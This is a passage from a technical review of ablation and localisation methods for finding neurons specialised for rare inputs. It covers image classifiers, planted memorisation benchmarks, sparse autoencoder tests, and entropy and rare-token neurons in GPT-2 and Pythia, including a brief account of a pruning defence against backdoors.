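To tell whether S = 0.19 is unusual, the researcher needs to compare it with the scores of control neurons. The controls should come from the same layer as the candidate and have similar activations and outgoing weight vectors w of similar length. Otherwise, changing the candidate might do more damage only because it is more active or has larger outgoing weights.

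The controls should have similar firing rates and average activations to the strict neuron on the rare set and on the common set separately. Matching only the overall firing rate is not enough. The strict neuron fires on 0.07% of all inputs, but most other neurons with that rate will fire on something unrelated to the rare set. Ablating them would do almost nothing on rare inputs, so ablating the strict neuron would easily have a larger effect. If there are few suitable controls, the shuffled-column check is a useful substitute because it keeps the candidate's own activations.

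Suppose the researcher finds 199 suitable neurons whose values of S are mostly between −0.03 and 0.05, with a maximum of 0.08. Neuron D has a higher value than all of them, which gives a p-value of 1/200, while neuron E's value is typical of the group. If D was picked as the best of thousands of candidates, the researcher still has to measure it on new inputs and correct for the number of candidates.

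The controls in published studies vary in strictness. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their language-selective units with equal numbers of random units from the rest of the model, without matching activations. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used stricter controls. They studied models that listen to a person describing a picture and judge whether the speaker is cognitively healthy or impaired. For each group, they selected the 0.5% of the model's MLP neurons that fired more often for that group than for the other by the largest margin. They then ablated each set by zeroing its activations. For comparison, they ablated 20 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set.

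Seven of the 24 selected sets had significantly larger effects than the random ones. In one model, removing the neurons associated with healthy speakers reversed 88% of its correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random sets. Zhao and colleagues then tested the eight sets with the largest effects against neurons with similar firing rates and average activations, and six passed.

In the same study, a simple classifier could predict the diagnosis about as well from the activations of random neurons as from those of the selected ones. Many neurons therefore carried information about the diagnosis, but only some had a large effect on the model's answer.

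### Signed and absolute changes in loss

Removing a neuron can improve some predictions and harm others. If removal raises the loss by 0.3 on half the rare tokens and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, the average signed change is zero and the average absolute change is 0.3. If removal instead raises the loss by 0.3 on every rare token, both averages are 0.3.

The signed average measures whether the neuron helps with rare tokens overall, while the absolute average measures how much it affects them, for better or worse. The two can differ greatly for confidence neurons, for example, which mainly change how confident a model's predictions are. Because an absolute average can't be negative, even a random disturbance gets a positive score, so a random control is even more important than it is for a signed average.

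Taking the absolute value at the end of the calculation causes a different problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) measured neurons' specificity to one meaning of a word as the absolute difference between the change in perplexity for that meaning and the change for the other meaning. A group of neurons that matters more for the wrong meaning can therefore score as highly as one that matters more for the right meaning. Similarly, reporting |S| for rare inputs would give a neuron specialised in common inputs the same score as D. Reporting Δ_rare and Δ_common with their signs avoids this.

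### Activating a neuron

Ablation tests whether a neuron is necessary for a behaviour, given the rest of the network, but not whether it is sufficient to produce that behaviour. To test sufficiency, a researcher activates the neuron on inputs where it is normally inactive. For the strict neuron, this means setting its activation to 5 on common inputs and checking whether the model then behaves as it does on rare ones.

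The two tests can give different results. If two neurons carry the same signal and either is enough, removing one has no effect, but activating one may have the full effect. If a later layer responds only when both neurons fire, removing either has an effect, but activating one alone does nothing. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, groups of language neurons passed both tests.

Activating a neuron is more likely to produce unnatural values. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiply activations by up to 15. It is safer to stay within the range the neuron reaches on real rare inputs, though the combination with other neurons may still be unusual. The researcher should also activate random neurons with a matching output size for comparison. Any change that makes a model less certain shifts some probability from common tokens to rare ones, so a general rise in the probability of rare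 tokens is weak evidence. A rise specifically for the rare tokens that fit the context would be more convincing.

To test both directions, the researcher can take two sentences that differ only in one word, such as "zirconium" and "iron", and swap the neuron's activation between them. Li and Janson call this kind of replacement counterfactual ablation. It limits spoofing because most of the text is the same, but it works best when the two sentences split into matching tokens, and rare words often split into more tokens than common ones.

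### Backup components and group ablation

A neuron may have a role even if ablating it has no effect. Another neuron may already carry the same signal, as in the example of neuron B, or a later component may change its output in response to the ablation.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found compensation of the second kind in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind. When the researchers disabled one attention layer while the model was recalling facts, another had a larger effect on the output. An earlier hypothesis attributed this compensation to dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

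Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads in several families of models. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. One cause was the final normalisation step, which rescales the model's vector according to its overall size. If removing a head shrinks the vector, this step enlarges the remaining contributions. Small groups of neurons also helped to compensate. These studies removed attention heads and layers rather than single MLP neurons, but they show that a small rise in loss does not prove that the removed component had a small role.

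Group ablation can uncover a hidden role. Suppose neurons F and G carry the same signal about rare tokens.

| Neurons removed | Rise in rare loss | Rise in common loss |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| G | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| F and G | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Testing each neuron separately would miss both. But a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, so researchers usually need a criterion for choosing groups, such as similar activations, similar output columns or high selectivity scores. A large effect from a group of 50 doesn't show that all 50 matter, but removing them in stages can help show how many are responsible.

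Tests on groups also need random controls, because a larger disturbance may do disproportionately more damage. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type from MambaVision models, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the falls from removing each block alone. Shuffled changes of the same size compounded much less, so most of the extra damage came from losing what the blocks computed. But for pairs of neighbouring blocks, shuffled changes reproduced most of the extra damage if they preserved the alignment between the two blocks' changes.

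Another control is to match the overall damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends this because removing its core set of parameters greatly increased perplexity, which made a specific effect hard to distinguish from general failure. If removing 50 candidate neurons raises the average loss by 0.05, the researcher can remove random neurons until the average loss also rises by 0.05. If the candidates are specialists, removing them should raise the loss on rare inputs more than removing the random neurons does.

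### Selective units in image networks

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers disagreed over whether selective units in image classifiers are important. Morcos and colleagues studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They calculated each unit's class selectivity index, counting a whole channel as one unit in the two photograph networks. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

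The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, so removing the more selective channels in the CIFAR-10 network tended to do less damage. Early layers accounted for most of this correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, and suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

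*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but it also measured accuracy for each class. In one network, an AlexNet that sorted photographs into 365 types of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

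This damage barely changes overall accuracy because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test images. Together, the falls for youth hostels and bedrooms lower overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365 = 0.10 points. If a class made up one image in 10,000, a fall in its accuracy from 50% to zero would lower overall accuracy by 0.005 points.

For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class. Removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-affected class. This largely reconciles the two studies, because selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's average importance but a reasonable guide to its importance for particular classes.

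With 365 classes and only 200 test images for each, the largest fall in accuracy could be due to chance. If removing a unit changed 5% of predictions at random, with as many becoming correct as incorrect, the largest fall in any class would typically be about 5 points, much less than falls of 15 or 23 points. Zhou and colleagues ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found less concentrated damage. They also used units' selectivity to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. In two networks not used to fit the predictor, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

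They also removed units in groups, at each step choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units lowered that class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect. They appear to have chosen the units and measured the loss of accuracy on the same images, so these figures may be somewhat too high.

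Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation can't settle whether a network needs to learn selective units, because it removes a unit from a network that developed with that unit present. They instead changed the training objective to

loss = usual classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units, and a positive α encourages them. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

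| Network and data | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, α = 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, α = −3 | 0.12 | About the same as at α = 0 |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two points. Selectivity also fell in combinations of units, which suggests that the networks had not just moved it there from single units.

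These results show that the networks could classify images well with much less selectivity, but an ordinary network may still have come to depend on its selective units. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that Leavitt and Morcos did not go beyond ResNet18 and Tiny ImageNet, and hardly examined whether selectivity matters more at some stages of training than at others.

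The larger limitation for rare inputs is that Leavitt and Morcos reported average accuracy on data sets with equally common classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so a network that stopped recognising one of them would lose at most half a percentage point of average accuracy, which could go unnoticed within an overall gain of two points.

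## Checking the methods on planted rare inputs

When a search of an ordinary network finds no specialised neurons, nobody can tell whether the network has none or the search missed them. Researchers can avoid this by planting a rare case themselves, such as a wrong label, an invented person or a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data. They then know which inputs are rare and what the network had to learn about them, so they can count a method's misses and false alarms. Suppose a researcher plants a fact in 100 of a layer's 10,000 neurons. If a method returns 100 neurons and 40 are correct, its recall and precision are both 40%, compared with 1% for guessing.

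Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues point out in *LACUNA* (2026) that it is circular to locate the neurons with one trusted method and score other methods against it. This would take less work, but it measures whether two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

### Mislabelled images

An image with a random wrong label is a convenient rare input. Nothing else in the training data would lead a network to predict that label, so a network that does must have memorised the image. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave random wrong labels to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a small image network, ResNet-9, until it fitted nearly all of them. They then looked for the channels that each prediction depended on.

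For each image, the search calculates how strongly every channel affects

loss on this image − average loss on a random batch of training images

The search sets the channel with the largest gradient to zero, recalculates the gradients, and repeats until the prediction changes. The second term steers it away from channels that the network needs for inputs in general. Tiny changes can flip an image network's prediction, so Maini and colleagues also averaged the predictions over five noisy copies of the image to keep this fragility from distorting the search.

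Changing the prediction for an image required removing an average of 5.1 channels across 1,000 mislabelled images and 15.7 across 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Over 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Removing their channels also harmed predictions on the rest of the training set less than removing the channels for correctly labelled images did. The channels were scattered across many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

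Maini and colleagues conclude that a few neurons are responsible for memorising each example, but the low count could instead mean that the prediction is fragile, as with rare tokens that a language model gives a low probability. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" still shows whiskers and ears, so much of the network probably pushes the output towards "cat", and a small disturbance may be enough to restore that answer.

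The channels also can't each be exclusive to one image. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 5,000 were mislabelled, and five channels for each makes 25,000 assignments. A ResNet-9 typically has about 2,000 channels, so the average channel would be critical to about a dozen mislabelled images.

In another experiment, Maini and colleagues found that the network stored the wrong labels redundantly. They reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights, then retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce them. If the network loses the wrong labels after this retraining, that doesn't show that the original layer was needed to store them, because the retrained layer may have learned a different solution.

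They repeated this test with naturally atypical images, which a network usually gets wrong if it hasn't trained on them. This time every layer passed. Natural rare examples may therefore be even harder to localise than mislabelled ones.

### Choosing where a network memorises

Maini and colleagues also tried to choose in advance which neurons would memorise training images. Their method, example-tied dropout, keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons active throughout training. It assigns each training image a small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that image. After training, the researcher sets all the image-specific neurons to zero. The table shows accuracy before and after this step, counting the wrong label as correct for mislabelled images.

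| Data | Mislabelled training images | Other training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

All three data sets have ten classes, so random guessing would match about 10% of the wrong labels. The figures after removal are well below that, which suggests the network went back to predicting the images' true classes. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary dropout still fitted 99.5% of the wrong labels.

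Most of the correctly labelled images that the network lost were ambiguous, highly unusual or mislabelled in the original data, so the image-specific neurons had also memorised some natural rare examples. This is good evidence that training can confine memorisation to chosen neurons, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does so.

Work from 2025 extended these ideas to minority groups, such as waterbirds photographed on land. *FairDropout* adapted both the channel search and example-tied dropout. You et al. found that their ablations changed accuracy mainly for minority groups, and that learning the minority group opposed learning the majority. Maini et al. had found the same opposition between mislabelled and correctly labelled images, which pushed each layer's weights in nearly opposite directions for much of training.

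Minority groups are a weaker test of memorisation, however, because their labels are correct. A network can classify a waterbird on land by recognising the bird, without memorising the photograph. A channel that matters for this group could therefore be a bird detector. Ablating it on new photographs of waterbirds on land would help distinguish a bird detector from a channel that only stores training images, since ablating the latter should have little effect on new photographs.

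### Facts planted in chosen weights

Researchers who plant wrong labels know what a network memorised, but not where. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, also controlled the location. In their INJ benchmark, they selected a percentage of the neurons in each layer and taught the model a new piece of information by training only those neurons' weights. They then checked whether localisation methods could find those neurons. Their released code covers four models, from GPT-2 to the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia.

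One of the methods is zero ablation. Another, integrated gradients, adds up a neuron's gradient as its activation rises from zero to its actual value. Two others come from network pruning and search for a small set of neurons that the model needs to reproduce the text.

Their second benchmark, DEL, uses text that the model memorised during its original training, so its true location in the network is unknown. The benchmark removes the neurons that a method selects and checks whether the model forgets the target text but remembers other memorised text. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024), every method struggled to achieve both. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) similarly summarises the two benchmarks as showing that the methods can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but that removing them often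 affects other memorised sequences.

A method with good recall on planted neurons could therefore still mislabel other neurons as specialists in ordinary use. The planted case may also be too easy. Boglioni and colleagues object that Chang and colleagues trained the chosen weights without balancing this against general language modelling, which could make those weights stand out more than they would after ordinary training. Verbatim text may not even be stored in a compact location. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) cites evidence that a model's memory of a full paragraph is spread over many triggers and entangled with its general language abilities.

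Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights given to that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed into the same training run, could change all the weights. They then used unlearning methods to try to make the models forget the details of people from three of the groups.

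Each method's score was an AUC measuring how well its changes to each weight distinguished the planted weights from the rest, with 0.5 being no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. The existing method still suppressed the addresses almost as well.

The informed method also removed the email addresses more durably. Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models to answer questions about other people's details, then asked about the forgotten people up to 200 times each. Models treated with the informed method leaked the fewest addresses, but the best existing method was equally good at preventing leaks of numerical details such as phone numbers.

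These results show that changing some weights can suppress a memory stored largely in others. The same could be true of neurons. If ablating a neuron stops a model from recalling a fact, the model needs that neuron for recall, but the fact may be stored elsewhere.

However, LACUNA is not a fair test of methods that select whole neurons. The planted weights for the three groups make up 15% of the eligible weights and are scattered at random, so they also make up about 15% of almost any neuron's weights. A method that changed all the weights of its selected neurons equally would score close to 0.5, even if those were exactly the neurons the model used to recall the information.

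### Silent neurons and backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a network. The network works normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a certain pair of sunglasses in a photograph of a face. Since the trigger is absent from ordinary data, neurons that respond only to the trigger should be inactive on that data. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) used this premise to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger.

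Their defence records each neuron's average activation on clean inputs in the last convolutional layer, where a neuron again means a channel. It removes the least active neurons first and stops when accuracy on clean inputs has fallen by more than 4%. Fine-pruning adds a second step, fine-tuning, which briefly retrains the remaining network on clean data. They tested it on networks for recognising faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

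| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

With both steps, accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and for traffic signs it rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Fine-tuning alone often failed because a neuron that is inactive on clean data doesn't affect the loss there, so retraining on that data produces no gradient to change the neuron's weights.

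Removing neurons was a useful defence against the backdoor, but a poor way to identify the neurons that responded to the trigger. The trigger stopped working only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. The first neurons removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them affected neither accuracy nor the backdoor. Neurons that responded only to the trigger were removed next, followed by those needed for clean inputs.

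Suppose that removing 70 of a layer's 100 neurons disables the trigger, but only ten of the 70 responded to it. Calling all 70 "trigger neurons" would give a recall of 100% but a precision of only 14%. A neuron that is silent on clean data contributes little there, but it may do nothing on rare inputs either. The silent neurons in OPT posed the same problem, but here the researchers had the rare inputs and could check. The premise can also fail completely, because a network can use the same neurons for triggered and ordinary inputs.

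Backdoors also differ from natural rare inputs because their triggers were common in training. The trigger was absent from clean data but appeared in about 9% of the speech recordings and half the traffic-sign images used for training. The network therefore had far more opportunity to develop neurons for it than for a word that appears once per million tokens.

### Synthetic features with known firing rates

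Researchers can test sparse autoencoders without using a real network at all. They invent the features, mix them into artificial activations and check which ones the autoencoder recovers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An artificial activation vector is

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength (zero when the feature is absent) and b is a constant. The most common feature is present in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%, with about 34 present at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a more general one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

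The standard test trains an autoencoder with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. It matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, then treats the latent as a detector for that feature. Its precision and recall give a combined score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The benchmark averages this over all latents. A separate score pairs latents with features one to one and averages how closely their directions agree.

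Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct the input from smaller subsets of their latents, had the best average F1, about 0.88. Allowing more latents to be active at once raised recall but lowered precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained simple classifiers on the correct answers for the 4,096 most frequent features. These reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained enough information to detect those features more accurately than the autoencoders did.

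We can learn little about the rarest features from these scores. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, at least three-quarters of the features can't have their own latent. The averages also cover only features matched to a latent, so an autoencoder that perfectly detected the 4,096 most frequent features and ignored the rest would get full marks on both. The benchmark's rare features aren't very rare, either. One present in 0.05% of samples would appear about 100,000 times in training.

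Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested rare features more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. In one version, every feature was present in 0.625% of samples. In the other, the rates ranged from 6.3% down to about 0.0003%, or one sample in 316,000. Samples in both versions contained about 20 features on average.

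| Autoencoder | Features recovered, equal rates | Features recovered, unequal rates |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When the rates were unequal, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The TopK autoencoder provides the clearest evidence that rarity matters, because it recovered nearly all the features when the rates were equal. The other three autoencoders, which let the number of active latents vary between inputs, failed even with equal rates, so rarity can't be the only cause of their poor results.

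When the rates were unequal, all four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, even though they missed most features. The spread of rates helps explain this. Korznikov and colleagues drew the rates evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for almost 99%. An autoencoder that recovered exactly that 43% would miss every feature present in fewer than about one sample in 1,100, but those features make up only about 1% of what it has to reconstruct.

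The numbers might be less extreme in a real model. Feature directions overlap more in fewer dimensions, which makes the features harder to separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the typical overlap between a feature and its closest neighbour as roughly √(ln N / D), for N features in D dimensions. By this formula, the overlap in the test by Korznikov and colleagues was about 2.5 times that in SynthSAEBench. Both tests also assume that every feature is a straight direction, which may not be true of real networks.

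Whether an autoencoder benefits from learning a feature depends on the feature's strength as well as its frequency. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) varied both, with some features present in 2% of samples with a standard deviation of 1 and others present in 20% with a standard deviation of 0.2. A feature's contribution to the variance is its frequency times its squared standard deviation, which is 0.02 for each rarer feature and 0.008 for each more common one. Each rarer feature therefore contributes 2.5 times as much to the variance the autoencoder has to reconstruct, and the paper predicts that the rarer features will dominate when BatchTopK selects which latents to keep active.

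## Rare-token neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia

Three papers from 2025 report that GPT-2 and Pythia contain a small group of neurons with an unusually large influence on the prediction of rare tokens. Liu, Wang and Li wrote two of the papers, and Liu wrote the third alone. The papers use a measure of influence from a 2024 study of neurons that make a model more or less confident. Such neurons may account for much of what the three papers found.

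### Entropy neurons

A transformer turns its final vector x into predictions in two steps. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of x's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. The unembedding matrix W_U then converts the result into one logit per token. Leaving out some learned constants,

logits = W_U (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

A neuron in the last MLP layer can therefore affect the predictions in two ways. It can add something to x that W_U converts into higher logits for some tokens than for others. It can also make x larger, which increases the divisor and shrinks all the logits together. Suppose the entries of x have a variance of 81, so the divisor is 9. If a neuron adds an uncorrelated component with a variance of 19, the total variance is 100 and the divisor is 10. If W_U ignores the added component, every logit shrinks by 10%. The most likely token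 stays the same, but its lead over the others narrows. The entropy of the predictions usually rises, which means the model spreads its probability over more tokens.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, investigated why some neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 have long output weight vectors w but barely affect the logits directly. Training penalises large weights, so the vectors would probably have shrunk if the neurons did nothing useful.

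Stolfo and colleagues identified entropy neurons as those with a long w and a low variance of W_U w across the vocabulary, adjusted for the lengths of the vectors. When this variance is low, the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

They then mean-ablated neurons in GPT-2 Small and measured the average absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens from C4. They repeated the ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect. The two results hardly differed for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, and for some of those six only a small fraction of the effect was direct. LayerNorm accounted for roughly 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

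In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space of the final vector have almost no effect on any logit, because the unembedding matrix W_U maps them close to zero. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions, so they have little direct effect on the logits.

The clearest example is neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its mean and compared the results with the unchanged model. They found that the neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right but greatly reduces it when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the loss. The neuron is also very active on repeated passages, where the model tends to become confident. Capping it during the second copy of a repeated passage reduced the entropy by up to 70%, or by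 up to 20% when the repetition occurred naturally.

Later work supports this account. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three confidence neurons changed the entropy much more than the loss. The paper also reports that these neurons are inactive in the LayerNorm-free models, as expected if they work by changing the divisor. However, entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant), although post-training changes how confident models are.

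### Token-frequency neurons

A model with little information about the next token can predict each token in proportion to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that when Pythia-410M's predictions had higher entropy, they were closer to these frequencies. They then looked for neurons that move the predictions towards or away from the frequencies.

They counted how often each token occurs in the Pile and defined a vector v with one entry per token:

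v_i = ln f_i − average of ln f

where f_i is the frequency of token i. Adding c × v to the logits multiplies each token's probability by f_i^c, apart from a factor that is the same for all tokens. If c is −0.1, for example, a token that is 1,000 times rarer than another gains on it by a factor of 1,000^0.1, or about two.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that work this way by mean-ablating each neuron and measuring the change in loss. They then restored the original component of the logits along v and measured the change again. If restoring this component cancels much of the change, the neuron works mainly by shifting predictions along v. Restoring it cancelled about 60% of the change for the strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B. They called neurons of this kind token-frequency neurons.

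Neuron 417 in Pythia-410M's last layer raises the logits of rare tokens and lowers those of common ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues infer that this happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The neuron also reduces the model's confidence, which raises the loss on tokens the model already predicts correctly. A researcher who looked only at its effect on rare tokens could call it a rare-token neuron.

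### The rare-token plateau

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, used almost the same procedure to look for neurons that affect rare tokens. They mean-ablated each neuron in the last MLP layer and averaged the absolute change in loss on rare tokens, using a sample of 25,088 tokens from C4. They then ranked the neurons by this influence and plotted influence against rank, with logarithms on both axes. A power law appears as a straight line on such a plot:

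ln(influence) ≈ β − κ ln(rank)

In Pythia-410M, about 11% of neurons, in the middle of the ranking, followed the power law. The top 1.7% had more influence than it predicts, and Liu and colleagues called this group the plateau and its members rare-token neurons. The influence of the remaining 87.4% fell faster than the power law predicts, so they contributed very little.

The name "plateau" is slightly misleading, because the curve falls about as steeply there as in the power-law region, but from a higher level. A neuron belongs to the plateau because it is further above the fitted line than expected, so the plateau's size depends partly on which ranks the researcher uses to fit the line.

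The definition of a rare token and the size of the plateau both changed between papers.

| | *Emergent Specialization* | *Distributed Specialization* | *No Clustering, No Routing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile of frequency, and correctly spelled English words | Below the 15th percentile, excluding the very rarest | Below the 50th percentile (main text) or under 100 occurrences (appendix) |
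| Common tokens | No results reported | Above the 15th percentile | Above the 50th percentile (main text) or over 10,000 occurrences (appendix) |
| Plateau | 1.7% of neurons | About 1% | The top 15–20 neurons |

These plateaus differ more than the percentages suggest. The last MLP layer has 4,096 neurons in Pythia-410M and 6,400 in GPT-2 XL, so 1.7% of the Pythia layer is about 70 neurons and 1% of the GPT-2 layer is 64. A plateau of 15–20 neurons is at most 0.5% of either layer. Liu and colleagues say their qualitative findings held at several percentile cut-offs, but the three papers don't show whether different cut-offs identify the same neurons.

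### Training and co-activation

Pythia's developers released copies of the models from different stages of training, so Liu and colleagues could follow the plateau as it formed. Early in training, the most influential neurons were close to the power-law line. Later, roughly the top four rose above it, and by late training roughly the top 20 were above it. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the gradual formation of a subnetwork for rare tokens. But a network must also learn to regulate its confidence, so confidence neurons could produce the same pattern.

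*Emergent Specialization* also examines whether the plateau neurons are active at the same time. In its main text, the average cosine similarity between two neurons' activations is 0.41 within the rare-token groups and 0.03 among random neurons. The appendix instead gives average correlations, separately for neurons that boost and neurons that suppress rare tokens, and these are far smaller.

| Model | Boosting neurons | Suppressing neurons | Random neurons |
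|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.036 | 0.052 | 0.007 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.036 | 0.016 | −0.007 |

In GPT-2 Large, neither group is more correlated than the random neurons. Even the highest value in the table, 0.052, means that one neuron's activation explains less than 0.3% of the variance in another's.

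The two measures can disagree because correlation subtracts each neuron's mean activation and cosine similarity doesn't. If two uncorrelated neurons both have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine similarity between their activations is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²)

This equals 0.41 when μ is about 0.83σ. Neurons that are usually somewhat active could therefore have a cosine similarity of 0.41 without their activations rising and falling together. This may explain the discrepancy, though Liu and colleagues don't report the mean activations needed to check. If it does, the correlations are the better evidence, and they show little coordination.

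The paper's abstract also states that rare-token neurons avoid being active at the same time as other neurons. Avoidance would produce clearly negative correlations, but the correlations between rare-token and random neurons in the appendix are practically zero, ranging from −0.004 to 0.006.

*Distributed Specialization* uses another measure, effective dimensionality. Liu and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix of the activations of a group of neurons, counted the principal components (uncorrelated combinations of neurons, ordered by variance) needed to explain 95% of the variance, and divided that count by the number of neurons. In all five models, the result was lower for plateau neurons (0.72–0.81) than for random neurons (0.82–0.90). Liu and colleagues conclude that plateau neurons tend to be active together.

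However, unequal variances can produce the same result. Suppose 100 neurons are independent, and 50 have a variance of 10 while the other 50 have a variance of 1. The total variance is 550, and 95% of that is 522.5. The first 50 neurons contribute 500, so 23 of the others are needed to reach 95%. The effective dimensionality is 73/100 = 0.73, close to the lowest figure for the plateau neurons, even though these neurons are independent. Neurons selected for their large influence may well have unusually variable activations. Rescaling every neuron's activations to the same variance before the calculation would remove this problem.

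### Weight spectra

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of specialisation in the neurons' weights. They put the weight vectors of a group of neurons into a matrix W, one row per neuron, and calculated the eigenvalues of WWᵀ/d, where d is the length of each vector. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the distribution has a heavy tail. The Hill estimator measures this:

α = [ (1/k) Σ ln(λ_i / λ_k) ]⁻¹

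The sum covers the k largest eigenvalues, and a lower α means a heavier tail. According to Heavy-Tailed Self-Regularization theory, heavy tails develop as a network learns useful correlations, and an α below 2 typically indicates specialisation.

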